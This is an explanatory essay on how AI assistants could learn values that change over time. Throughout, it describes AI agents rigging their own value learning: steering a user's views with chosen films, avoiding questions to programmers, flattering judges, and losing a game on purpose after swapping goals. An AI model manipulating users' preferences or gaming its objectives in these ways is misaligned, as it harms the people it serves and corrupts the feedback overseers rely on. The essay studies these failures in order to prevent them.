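He names three things that can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability in what someone would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Ana would complain whether or not she got the fish. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. He first proposed that as these grow, the AI should become more reluctant to act on a "yes" than to heed a "no", but in the same paper he moved these thresholds out of the starting procedure because they might make a poor procedure too hard to replace with a better one.

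That change shows how little the design holds fixed. The engineers write an initial procedure, and the AI learns about people's minds and about the world. But the AI must also work out what procedure people would want, and the initial procedure ends by writing that one as its successor. The successor may replace the original entirely, and might not extrapolate anything. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

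Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. He isn't sure this is wise, because Americans from 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, including many of its improvements.

He accepts that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. That seems to me too permissive if the endpoint is supposed to count as Ana's values.

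If two reasonable procedures would give different answers about fish, the engineers decide the matter by choosing a procedure, because her own rule doesn't determine the answer.

Yudkowsky intended his proposal for a superintelligent AI acting for humanity, and he was much more cautious about one person helping another. He thought a helpful friend shouldn't extrapolate someone's wishes beyond the point where that person would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives.

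### An assistant that chooses what it will learn

*Value learners & wireheading* reports Dewey's observation that the agent can't deliberately raise the probability of any candidate if the weights on the candidates are well behaved. But in practice people supply the updates, and the agent can affect people. As a test, the post suggests asking whether pressing a button that rewrote human brains would raise the AI's expected utility.

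*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this problem with an agent that thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that its programmers would say "cake" if it asked. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. Otherwise it will remain undecided, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. A subtler agent could question people when they were tired, or phrase its questions to get the answers it wanted.

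Ana's assistant could do the same with films. Suppose it has to book her a holiday. A week's fishing is worth +10 if her values permit fishing and −10 if they condemn it, and a week's walking is worth +4 either way. The assistant can first show her either a documentary, after which she will condemn fishing with probability 0.9, or a video feed, after which the probability is 0.2. It treats whatever she says afterwards as her values.

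- With the documentary, it expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6.
- With the feed, it expects 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8.

It therefore shows her the feed, and would do so even if the feed wasted two points' worth of her time by either standard. It can do this without telling her anything false. Tomašev and colleagues cite work from 2022 that formalises the same incentive for recommender systems.

### Learning a fixed fact instead

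The assistant would behave differently if it used Ana's reactions as evidence about something that neither film could change, such as whether the values she already had condemn fishing. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 that they do. It also assumes that everyone with such values would condemn fishing after the documentary, as would three quarters of everyone else, but that after the feed only a third of people with such values would, and nobody else. These assumptions give the same probabilities that Ana would condemn fishing, 0.9 after the documentary and 0.2 after the feed.

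| What Ana watches | What she then says | Probability | Credence if her word is final | Credence about her earlier values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | Fishing is wrong | 0.9 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Documentary | Fishing is fine | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed | Fishing is wrong | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed | Fishing is fine | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |

If what she says settles the question, the expected credence that she condemns fishing is 0.9 with the documentary and 0.2 with the feed. If the assistant is learning about her earlier values, it is 0.6 with either. In the second case, the assistant can choose a more or less informative film, but it can't choose one that it expects to raise or lower its credence.

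It also changes its choice of film, picking the documentary. After the documentary, it will book the fishing only if Ana still approves, so it expects a value of 4.6. After the feed, it will never be confident enough to do so, so it expects 4, the same as if it showed her nothing. By this standard, the first assistant's plan to show the feed and then trust her answer is worth only 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.8.

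Armstrong calls the requirement that no action change the expected credence "conservation of expected ethics", and notes that it is close to van Fraassen's Reflection. It constrains the AI's beliefs about values, not the values themselves. Ana was right not to defer in advance to what the feed would make her think about fish pain, because there was a fact about fish that she could get wrong. The second assistant makes a similar correction on her behalf, moving its credence only to 0.5 when she approves of fishing after the feed. The first can't correct for anything because it defines her values as whatever she says.

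The second assistant still depends on the assumed effects of the films. If the designer is wrong about how people with different values react to the documentary, the assistant's conclusions will be wrong even though its expected credence stays at 0.6.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave this contrast precise definitions. In their terms, a learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R after each complete history h. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come entirely from learning which environment μ the agent is in:

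P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over what might happen. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent she asks tells her.

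| What the parents would say | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| The same thing, but the child doesn't know what | Uninfluenceable |
| Either answer with equal probability, independently of each other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the second case, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. But if the parents disagree, her career depends on whom she asks, so she isn't finding out a fact that both of them know.

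A chess example shows why that is dangerous. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap its goals, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The chance that it will end up wanting white to win is 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps its goals and loses on purpose.

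Armstrong's 2015 paper proposed a stronger condition that rules this out. It requires the expected credence to stay the same given any fact, including which side the agent plays. Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that meets this condition, or whether the condition was too strong to be useful.

Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose a child chooses a career by asking one parent. The mother would say "banker", which is worth 10, and the father would say "doctor", which is worth 1, but asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The child asks the mother and scores 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would have been better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's because it avoids the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never does this, and that any riggable learner would do it under some relabelling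 of its rewards.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid with one parent on each side, money above and a stethoscope below. Each step lowered the agent's reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with one that tried to do whatever she would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own measure | Its true score | Score of the other learner |
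|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first two cases, the ordinary learner already knows what the parents would say. It makes a pointless trip to hear one answer and avoids hearing the other. These are toy agents, but they manipulated because it scored well, without anyone programming them to.

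### Aiming at something the AI can't affect

The better learner in that experiment uses a counterfactual, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An AI told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago gains nothing by tampering. If it is told to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write that function itself. But if it is told to maximise the function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the AI on, it again gains nothing by tampering, because what it writes is not evidence of what would have been there without it.

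For Ana, the target might be what she would have concluded by December without the assistant. This removes the assistant's reason to show her the feed, but somebody else may still have corrupted a process that the AI can't influence. In the original story, Ana found the videos without the assistant's help, so her September judgment would count in full.

The designer also has to choose the counterfactual. On the grid, the mother's answer counted as correct only because the default behaviour was to walk to her. With a different default, the father's answer would have counted as correct instead. For Ana, the designer has to decide whether the default includes the documentary, the feed or neither.

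The same problem has a technical version. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is rich enough, any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one. But for the parents with independent answers, the matching process uses strange goals. If both parents would say "banker", its reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The process is learning about a fixed fact, but that isn't much help if nobody cares about the fact.

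Perhaps the largest drawback is that people can't easily correct such an AI. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to get a lot right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". If Ana notices in October that her assistant misunderstood her, she will want to correct it, but an assistant that takes her corrections as final has a reason to influence them.

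*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who share a reward over many rounds. The person's preference can change every round, and the assistant sees only her actions and the resulting reward. Its algorithms reach about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall per round is about 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million.

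But the guarantee assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. It would cover Ana's year if her views would have changed the same way whatever the assistant did. When later preferences can depend on earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to help optimally. Their proof lets an adversary pick the preferences, which may be harsher than anything Ana would do, but it isn't clear how much the limits would ease if the influence were milder.

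Even asking someone what she wants can change what she wants. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people often come to like an option more because they chose it, especially when their initial preference was weak. If Ana has no firm view about cell-grown salmon, asking her to choose may lead her to favor whichever option she picks.

Some designers influence people's answers on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI learns a reward function from people's choices between examples of behaviour. It randomly assigned people to different kinds of training or on-screen information to test whether these could bring their choices closer to the preference model the algorithm assumes. The participants had already learned the true reward function, so their answers could be checked against it. Training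 Ana to express her view of fishing in a form her assistant can use might also help, but nobody has a correct answer to check the result against.

### Making the AI indifferent

Another remedy leaves the AI able to affect what it learns but removes its incentive to do so. *Proper value learning through indifference* illustrates this with charitable donations. Suppose you give £10 a day to a malaria charity, and someone wants you to give it to Oxfam instead, which you think does a tenth as much good per pound. If they agree to give £9 to the malaria charity when you switch, you lose nothing by switching, because you think your £10 to Oxfam does as much good as the remaining £1 would have done.

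An AI can receive the compensation directly in its score. Suppose it now maximises u and will switch to v when it gets a certain signal. On switching, its score becomes

v − E(v | it switches) + E(u | it does not switch).

Suppose the assistant expects a score of 10 on u, which rewards serving the view that fishing is fine, and 4 on v, which rewards serving the view that it is wrong. If Ana comes to condemn fishing, the assistant's score becomes v − 4 + 10, which it also expects to be 10. It therefore has no reason to hide the documentary from her or push the feed on her. Armstrong shows that such an agent fully pursues u until the switch and v after it, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch.

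An indifferent assistant also gains nothing by learning. If designers want it to ask Ana questions, they have to add a separate incentive to ask. The assistant is then no longer fully indifferent, though Armstrong thinks designers could measure how far it departs from indifference. Indifference also gives the assistant no reason to prefer honest persuasion. If Ana had to watch either the feed or the documentary, and the feed were a penny cheaper, the assistant would choose the feed.

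The assistant also disregards what it will care about later. In January, it might cancel Ana's place on a vegetarian cooking course to save her a pound, even though it expects that the values it serves in March will make the course very important. Armstrong regards this as a necessary feature of indifference, but admits it may be undesirable. He also mentions the concern that such an agent might not protect the mechanism that updates its values, or might build other agents without such a mechanism.

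One commenter on the post objected that the AI passively accepts values others force on it instead of learning them, and that it wouldn't resist a saboteur. The reply was that the AI accepts changes only through channels its designers have specified, such as certain conversations with certain people. That restriction helps against a stranger who tries to change the AI's values directly, but not against a feed that changes what Ana says in an approved conversation.

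Another reader asked why a value learner would need indifference, since tampering with evidence only destroys information about the true utility function. The reply was that this reasoning holds only if the AI believes it can't affect whatever its designers have defined as the true utility function. Defining such a function safely is much harder than pointing to an input that programmers control. Indifference can produce some of the same good behaviour in the simpler design.

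### The order of the inputs

An assistant that has solved all these problems and knows Ana's revision rule perfectly still might not know what she values. Suppose she rates fishing from 0 (fine) to 1 (wrong), starts at 0.5, and moves halfway towards the message of whatever she watches. The documentary's message is 1 and the feed's is 0.

| Order | After the first | After the second | Her verdict |
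|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary, then feed | 0.75 | 0.375 | More fine than wrong |
| Feed, then documentary | 0.25 | 0.625 | More wrong than fine |

The rule and the films are the same in both rows, but the verdict depends on which film comes last. An AI that wanted a particular verdict would only have to choose the order of the films. *Proper value learning through indifference* lists the choice of order among the subtler ways an AI could steer its own values, and Armstrong thinks it would be hard to detect. He suggests that an AI could also exploit people's different reactions to pulling a lever and pushing a man in front of a train, by collecting whichever answers generalise in the direction it wants.

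The designer could have the AI extrapolate Ana's judgments by conditionalization, which gives the same result in either order. But people don't seem to revise their moral judgments that way, so the result might not be one Ana would reach herself. Alternatively, the AI could try every order and act only where the results agree, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's advice about spread. In this example, the results disagree about fishing, so the AI would reach no conclusion about it.

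A defender of the fixed-rule view therefore also needs a standard for which inputs the rule should get, and in what order. If the standard comes from Ana, she might revise it after watching the films. If it comes from the designer, it serves the same purpose as legitimacy does in the changing-values view.

### Extrapolating values that won't hold still

The mutable-values objection applies this point to whole societies. What people value depends on their upbringing, their culture and the technology around them, and a powerful AI would affect all three. An AI with the goal of satisfying human values, whatever they are, might protect that goal from any tampering and still change what the goal refers to by changing people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls a target's change over time the dynamic problem, and separates it from the problems of choosing a target and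 finding out what people want.

Yudkowsky recognized part of this problem. Extrapolated volition predicts what people will value, but its output would be one of the main influences on those values. He was still working out how to prevent an infinite recursion.

It is also very hard to predict how people would have "grown up farther together". Small accidents can change a culture's direction, and a forecast would have to include the decisions of the AIs living in that culture, perhaps before they had made them. An AI might be able to predict people's values a few years ahead, but after that have only a wide range of possibilities. Yudkowsky proposes leaving options open where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet. That seems sensible, though it could leave the AI without guidance on the questions people most want to settle.

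Designers could instead fix the target at the values people held just before powerful AI arrived. The AI would have plenty of records to learn from and couldn't change the past. But those values would give little guidance on technologies nobody had thought of, and fixing them would preserve whatever moral mistakes people were making at the time. A softer version would let values change but penalise the AI more the further they moved from the starting point. Designers would then have to decide how to measure the distance between two moral outlooks and how large to make the penalty.

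There is also no obvious set of values that people would have if nothing had influenced them, because all children are influenced by where they grow up. An AI could try to work out what people would value if no AI had affected them, but once AI has changed how people work, learn and talk to each other, it would have to imagine a different civilisation.

Other critics doubt that there is an endpoint worth looking for. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to the assumption that an idealised, hypothetical state reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express now. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and aims at many goals pursued by many people. Yudkowsky could reply that he doesn't assume a coherent endpoint either, since his AI is supposed to shut down if people's wishes don't cohere.

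*The Specification Trap* (2025) considers the defence that designers should encode the procedure by which people construct their values rather than the values themselves, which is very close to the fixed-rule view. It also considers appealing to people's preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values, but argues that these preferences are values too, so people will disagree about them in the same way. Retraining the AI regularly would keep its information about people's values up to date, but it would still optimise a fixed target between updates.

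*Position* (2026) keeps the idea of an idealised target but adds a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even extrapolated wishes can't override. An AI following extrapolated volition might deceive people because it concluded that they would endorse a kindly deception, but the floor forbids this. It would stop Ana's assistant from showing her a documentary with invented experiments, but it might well allow a month of genuine videos of people enjoying a day's fishing.

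## AI designs that leave revision to people

If nobody can write a procedure for extrapolating Ana's values that is safe to run unattended, a designer has two other options. The open-revision view leads fairly naturally to an assistant that keeps accepting her corrections, including corrections to how it learns. The changing-values view leads fairly naturally to an assistant that limits how much it influences her while she makes up her own mind.

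### Correction at every level

Abram Demski calls his research agenda for the first design Learning Normativity. By "normativity" he means correct behaviour, in roughly the sense that a sentence can be correct English. People learn English without knowing all its rules, and the rules they can state don't quite match how good speakers talk. Demski hopes an AI could learn what people want in the same way, without a perfect example to copy or a perfect teacher.

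Demski explains in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that with value learning, designers don't have to specify a perfect goal, but they then need a perfect procedure for learning one, and an imperfect procedure can do similar damage. Having the AI learn the procedure moves the problem up another level. Demski would have the system accept corrections from people at every level and treat nothing they say as final.

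Ana might give her assistant feedback of quite different kinds:

- "Don't order salmon this week" corrects a conclusion.
- "Pain matters more to me than taste" tells it how to value dinners.
- "Ignore what I say about food after an evening of videos" tells it how to learn what she values.

She may be unsure of any of these, so the assistant should be able to accept uncertain feedback. It should also be able to change its mind about what she meant, which Demski calls reinterpretable feedback. For example, if she later asks for salmon grown from cells, she may have meant "no animal that suffered" when she said "no salmon".

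Ana won't have the patience to comment on every level, and few people have opinions about how a machine should learn to learn. Demski therefore wants the assistant to apply what it learns at one level to the others. If Ana's hurried answers about dinner prove unreliable, her hurried answers about how to interpret her probably are too. If the assistant had to learn each level separately, it would stay so uncertain at the higher levels that it could hardly learn at the lower ones, because it wouldn't know how to interpret anything she told it.

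Ana might also object to how the assistant reached a conclusion, such as deciding that she likes fishing because she had watched a lot of it. If she tells it not to reason that way, it should stop drawing similar conclusions from what she watches, without her having to find each one. Demski wants such feedback to apply to every step of the reasoning behind a conclusion. The easy way to do this is to add a component that supervises the rest of the system, but then nobody can correct that component.

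### What the algorithm would need

A simple Bayesian system can delete a hypothesis that a person rejects, but this doesn't teach it to avoid similar ones. It could use a second layer of hypotheses to learn which ones in the first layer are harmful, but some in the second layer may be harmful too. Demski concludes that the hypotheses need to evaluate one another and themselves, which makes learning circular.

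The assistant might give a credence of 0.5 to each of the two rules that fitted Ana's year, the evidence rule and the immersion rule. After weeks of videos, Ana says that fishing is fine, which is three times as likely if she follows the immersion rule. Ordinary conditionalization lowers the credence in the evidence rule to 0.25. But the evidence rule might come with the advice to ignore anything she says after weeks of videos. Because the assistant half believes the rule, it might give that advice half weight and count her remark at half strength, which lowers the credence only to 0.37. The advice then deserves less weight, so the credence should drop to 0.33, and it eventually settles near 0.32.

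A different way of weighting the advice would give a different answer, and probability theory doesn't determine which weighting to use. Demski says that this kind of update seems to break Bayes' law and that it is unclear how it should work. He adds that standard Bayesian theory guarantees good long-run performance at predicting observations, but not at learning from feedback about hypotheses.

A reader suggested that the system could keep a log of its thoughts, with a component that reads the log and modifies the system, sometimes including the component itself. Demski agreed that this requirement might not be very hard to meet by itself. He was more worried that separate solutions to his requirements wouldn't work together.

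His own attempt builds on quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a range of plans that people consider fairly safe and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction, instead of choosing the plan with the highest score. Suppose one in a thousand ordinary weekly menus would make Ana ill. If the assistant picks at random from the top tenth, the risk is at most one in a hundred, however mistaken its scores are. But someone still has to supply the scores and the starting range.

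Recursive quantilizers apply the method to decision procedures. The system starts with a range of procedures, uses a promising one to select the next, and looks for one that would keep selecting itself. When a person objects to a procedure, the system also lowers its confidence in the starting points that lead to it. Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, reports that Demski himself thinks the approach doesn't achieve reinterpretable feedback and may not really achieve feedback on reasoning.

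The review also questions the comparison with language. Newspapers and novels have different standards for handling facts, so there may be no single correct English for an AI to approach. A level that accepts feedback about itself would end the regress, but the result would depend heavily on the system's starting assumptions. Two systems with different assumptions could take the same feedback from Ana and reach different conclusions about June.

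That would be a serious problem if the conclusion were meant to define Ana's values. It matters less if she can keep correcting the assistant, which seems closer to the spirit of radical probabilism. But her corrections are much less useful if the assistant can influence what she says.

### A model of preferences that an AI can change

Keswani and colleagues argue that a user will lose trust in an AI that misses legitimate changes in her moral preferences. But an AI built to follow every change has an incentive to change her preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues study this conflict with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

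An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the situation, and one reward function that scores each step. A DR-MDP adds a set Θ of cognitive states, which cover anything about the person that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. If the situation is s, the person is in state θ and the AI takes action a, the model gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state:

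T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores every step, including steps taken while the person is in another state. So in January, Ana can have a view about what the assistant should show her in September.

If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the AI should presumably follow it. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists. The designer then has to choose an objective that scores a whole history, which means deciding whose evaluation counts.

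Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. As he originally is, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at −100 and 100. With three steps, the objectives compare as follows:

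| Objective | Whose scores count | Show conspiracies every time | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he is at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would be without the AI | −300 | 30 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, with no influence allowed | Ruled out | 30 |
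| Myopic reward | Bob now, counting one step only | −100 | 10 |
| Privileged reward: original Bob | The Bob the designer trusts | −300 | 30 |
| Privileged reward: conspiracy theorist | The Bob the designer trusts | 300 | −300 |
| ParetoUD | Every Bob, compared with inaction | Ruled out | Allowed |

The first two objectives turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles a standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers. A chatbot trained that way can do well by flattering the people who judge it.

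Several other objectives look sensible here but fail in other cases. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, an AI optimising either initial reward or myopic reward keeps him one. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI optimising either initial reward or natural shifts reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. Myopic reward also favours clickbait, because it counts the reader's click but not the later loss of trust.

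Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably help. With real-time reward, influencing Bob increases the AI's total reward only if it plans more than two steps ahead, whereas clickbait does so only if it plans a short way ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If changing her lets the AI earn a higher long-run average reward than it ever could otherwise, then changing her will maximise real-time reward once the AI plans far enough ahead.

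An AI can also influence people's preferences without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whichever job she does. At first she likes only delivering finished dishes, but each dish needs three onions, so a player who loved delivering onions could collect more reward. A robot that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and carries onions. A robot that maximises her initial reward may stop her from picking up an onion, in case she comes to like the job.

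Extrapolated volition belongs with privileged reward in this scheme. Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right evaluation, but the disagreement was about which one is right. It can also lead to surprising results, as Derek's case shows, because the best way to satisfy the trusted preferences may be to give the person different ones.

ParetoUD lets the AI act only if its plan scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that no other passing plan beats under one of those reward functions without scoring lower under another. For example, the assistant may show Ana a reliable article about fish pain if both the Ana who eats fish and the Ana who condemns eating fish would welcome it, but not if either would even slightly prefer not to see it.

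Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They also argue that a better formula may not be enough. In an example with the same numbers as Bob's, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa. She hates the nudges when she is tired but wants them when she has energy, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would trust the energetic Diana but not the conspiracy-minded Bob, yet any objective based only on the numbers must treat the two cases the same way.

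The numbers may be incomplete, but having Bob's original self object much more strongly than −100 would not settle the comparison, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his score too, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding information about how each change came about would help, but someone would have to judge which information matters. Carroll and colleagues still think that acceptable assistants may be possible, since people often help friends whose views are changing, even without a theory of how to do so.

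### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think inaction is a poor ideal because any system that structures what people see will affect what they want. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's news feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. They propose constructive alignment, which means regulating how an AI influences the preferences people form.

Their model tracks the state of the world, the person's layered preferences, her beliefs, the AI's action, and how the system presents information and choices. The last is separate from the action because designers usually control it. A feed that starts the next video automatically may change Ana's tastes whichever videos the algorithm picks. The AI tries to improve her well-being over time, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

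- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of her preferences, such as her cravings and her commitments.
- Reflective endorsement requires that she not reject the whole course of events when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence limits how far the AI moves her preferences from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making her factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where her preferences depend on them.
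- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping her options open when the AI is unsure what she wants.

Each constraint covers a weakness in another. A desire machine would easily pass reflective endorsement and inner coherence, since its user would approve of everything and feel no conflict. Bounded influence is meant to rule it out. Epistemic integrity would also count against the fishing videos if they lowered Ana's credence that fish feel pain below what the evidence supports. If they only made her care less about pain, it would not apply, because Kanwal and Tran restrict it to factual errors.

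For bounded influence, they compare the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. The gap at time t is the distance between the preferences the person can be expected to have under each:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]).

The gap may never exceed a limit δ_max, and the sum of the gaps over the period may not exceed a budget B. Suppose Ana rates eating fish from 0 (fine) to 1 (wrong). She would stay at 0.6 without the assistant, but an article it shows her moves her to 0.7 permanently. The gap between her ratings with and without the assistant is then 0.1 every month, which adds up to 1.2 after a year. If δ_max is 0.2 and B is 1, showing her that one article is enough to exceed the budget, even though the gap stays below δ_max.

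That seems too strict if Ana just remembers an honest lesson. The formula may also be too lax, because it compares averages. An assistant equally likely to push Ana's rating up to 0.9 or down to 0.3 would leave her expected rating at 0.6, so the formula would show no influence. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. A designer could fix these details by comparing whole distributions of preferences and separately limiting how fast the gap grows.

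The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran say that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor for an educational AI. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is a bad guide when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. In those cases, the AI may have to intervene to preserve that person's agency. They leave the baseline, the limits and the measures of distance for others to choose, and suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence.

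### What happens across a society

An assistant that barely changes any one user could still change a society if millions of people use similar assistants. Tomašev and colleagues simulate this with 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. They represent each user's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions for issues shared by the whole society and 20 for local ones. The standard simulation runs for 10,000 steps.

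In the model, four things move a user's values at every step: random exploration, the average view of her neighbours, her assistant's record of her past values, and what she learns from her surroundings. The values that would serve her best in those surroundings drift over time and sometimes jump. The closer her own values are to them, the better off she is. She uses her assistant more when its record of her values is accurate.

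The more strongly assistants pulled people towards their recorded values, the worse off people were and the longer they took to recover from a sudden shift in their surroundings. Recovery was especially slow when the pull was above 0.25 and the assistants' learning rate was below 0.1. After one very large shift, people with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 remained poorly adapted to their new surroundings and kept using their assistants.

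A simplified version with one user shows why. Suppose the best values move steadily by v per step. An assistant that learns at rate λ ends up trailing her by v/λ, and it pulls her back by α times that distance. She learns from her surroundings at rate w, so to keep up she needs

w × (her lag) = v + αv/λ.

With the paper's standard values for drift (v = 0.002) and learning (w = 0.05), this gives the following results:

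| Assistant's pull α | Assistant's learning rate λ | Its lag behind the user | The user's lag behind her surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

The assistant's record is equally accurate in the first three rows, and by the paper's formula users would rely on it for about 99.8% of their tasks in all three, even though the user in the third row lags six times as far behind as the user in the first. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The last row shows that a faster learning rate offsets a strong pull.

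The delay can also spread to institutions. If the surroundings move partly towards what people currently value, they change more slowly when users do. With the same values for v and w, and surroundings that respond to users at a rate of 0.05, society moves at half the speed of outside change when assistants exert no pull, and at one seventh of that speed with a pull of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1.

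Social influence from friends and neighbours can cause trouble even without AI. If two groups would do best at +1 and −1, strong enough influence brings both to 0, which suits neither. But moderate influence can be useful when people are exploring a lot, because it averages out random errors.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a user falls behind changes around her, an assistant should learn faster and weaken its pull towards her earlier values. To do this, the assistant has to know what her values ought to be. Their simulation is built on the assumption that following the surroundings is good, and they acknowledge that this fails when norms change for the worse. If everyone around Ana spent a month watching fishing videos, the model would classify her loyalty to her June judgment as a failure to adapt. In a society that was giving up protections for human rights, people might need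 a strong pull towards their earlier values.

### Asking people which values are wiser

People might supply that missing judgment themselves. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a moral graph. Each point is a value that participants have described, and each arrow records their votes that one value is wiser than another in a particular context. To count as wiser, the new value has to clarify what was important about the old one or balance it with other concerns, so deciding that something else matters isn't enough.

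To collect the votes, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 write stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and asked participants whether the change plausibly made the person wiser. They could answer yes, no or not sure. In Ana's case, a story might describe someone who at first refuses all fish and later refuses anything that probably suffered. The votes of a representative sample of Americans produced a graph with only one small cycle, a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the last.

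It is encouraging that the graph has few loops, because many would have made it useless as a guide. This is weaker evidence that the votes reflect wisdom, because the researchers wrote the stories to suggest the kind of improvement they were asking about. Philosophers change their answers with the order and wording of a case, and a well-told story could easily sway voters as much. The graph also records what other people think of a change like Ana's. She may reasonably want to hear their views without being bound by them.

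### Fixing a few things and leaving the rest open

A designer could instead give up on ranking values and have the AI protect the conditions under which people can keep revising them. The AI would guarantee a minimum level of welfare, prevent concentrations of power that would stop people from correcting mistakes, and make sure rival moral traditions survive. Within those limits, it would spread its credence over many moral views. It would leave reflection to people, whereas an AI following extrapolated volition would work out where their reflection would end and act on the answer.

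In one version of this idea, the AI changes its moral credences as little as new evidence or arguments allow. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.5 to the view that eating fish is fine, 0.3 to the view that it is wrong if fish feel pain, and 0.2 to the view that it is always wrong. A new argument then convinces the AI that its credences in the last two views should total 0.8. The smallest change, by the standard measure of information, keeps their ratio at three to two, so the three credences become 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32.

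This is Jeffrey conditioning again, so the revisable part of the design also follows a fixed rule. That rule doesn't determine the 0.8 or cover a moral view that nobody had thought of. Protected conditions that are too specific may preserve a moral mistake, while ones that are too vague won't stop the feed. A minimum of welfare is probably easier to agree on than the ethics of fishing, but people still disagree about whether it should protect fish.

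AI developers face a similar choice between fixed and flexible commitments when they write down values for their models. Tomašev and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents that set out goals, prohibitions and ways of resolving conflicts. They say that Anthropic, in its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, weighs clear rules, which are easier to predict and check, against judgment, which works better in new situations. They think an approach based on judgment should, in principle, hold up better as circumstances change.

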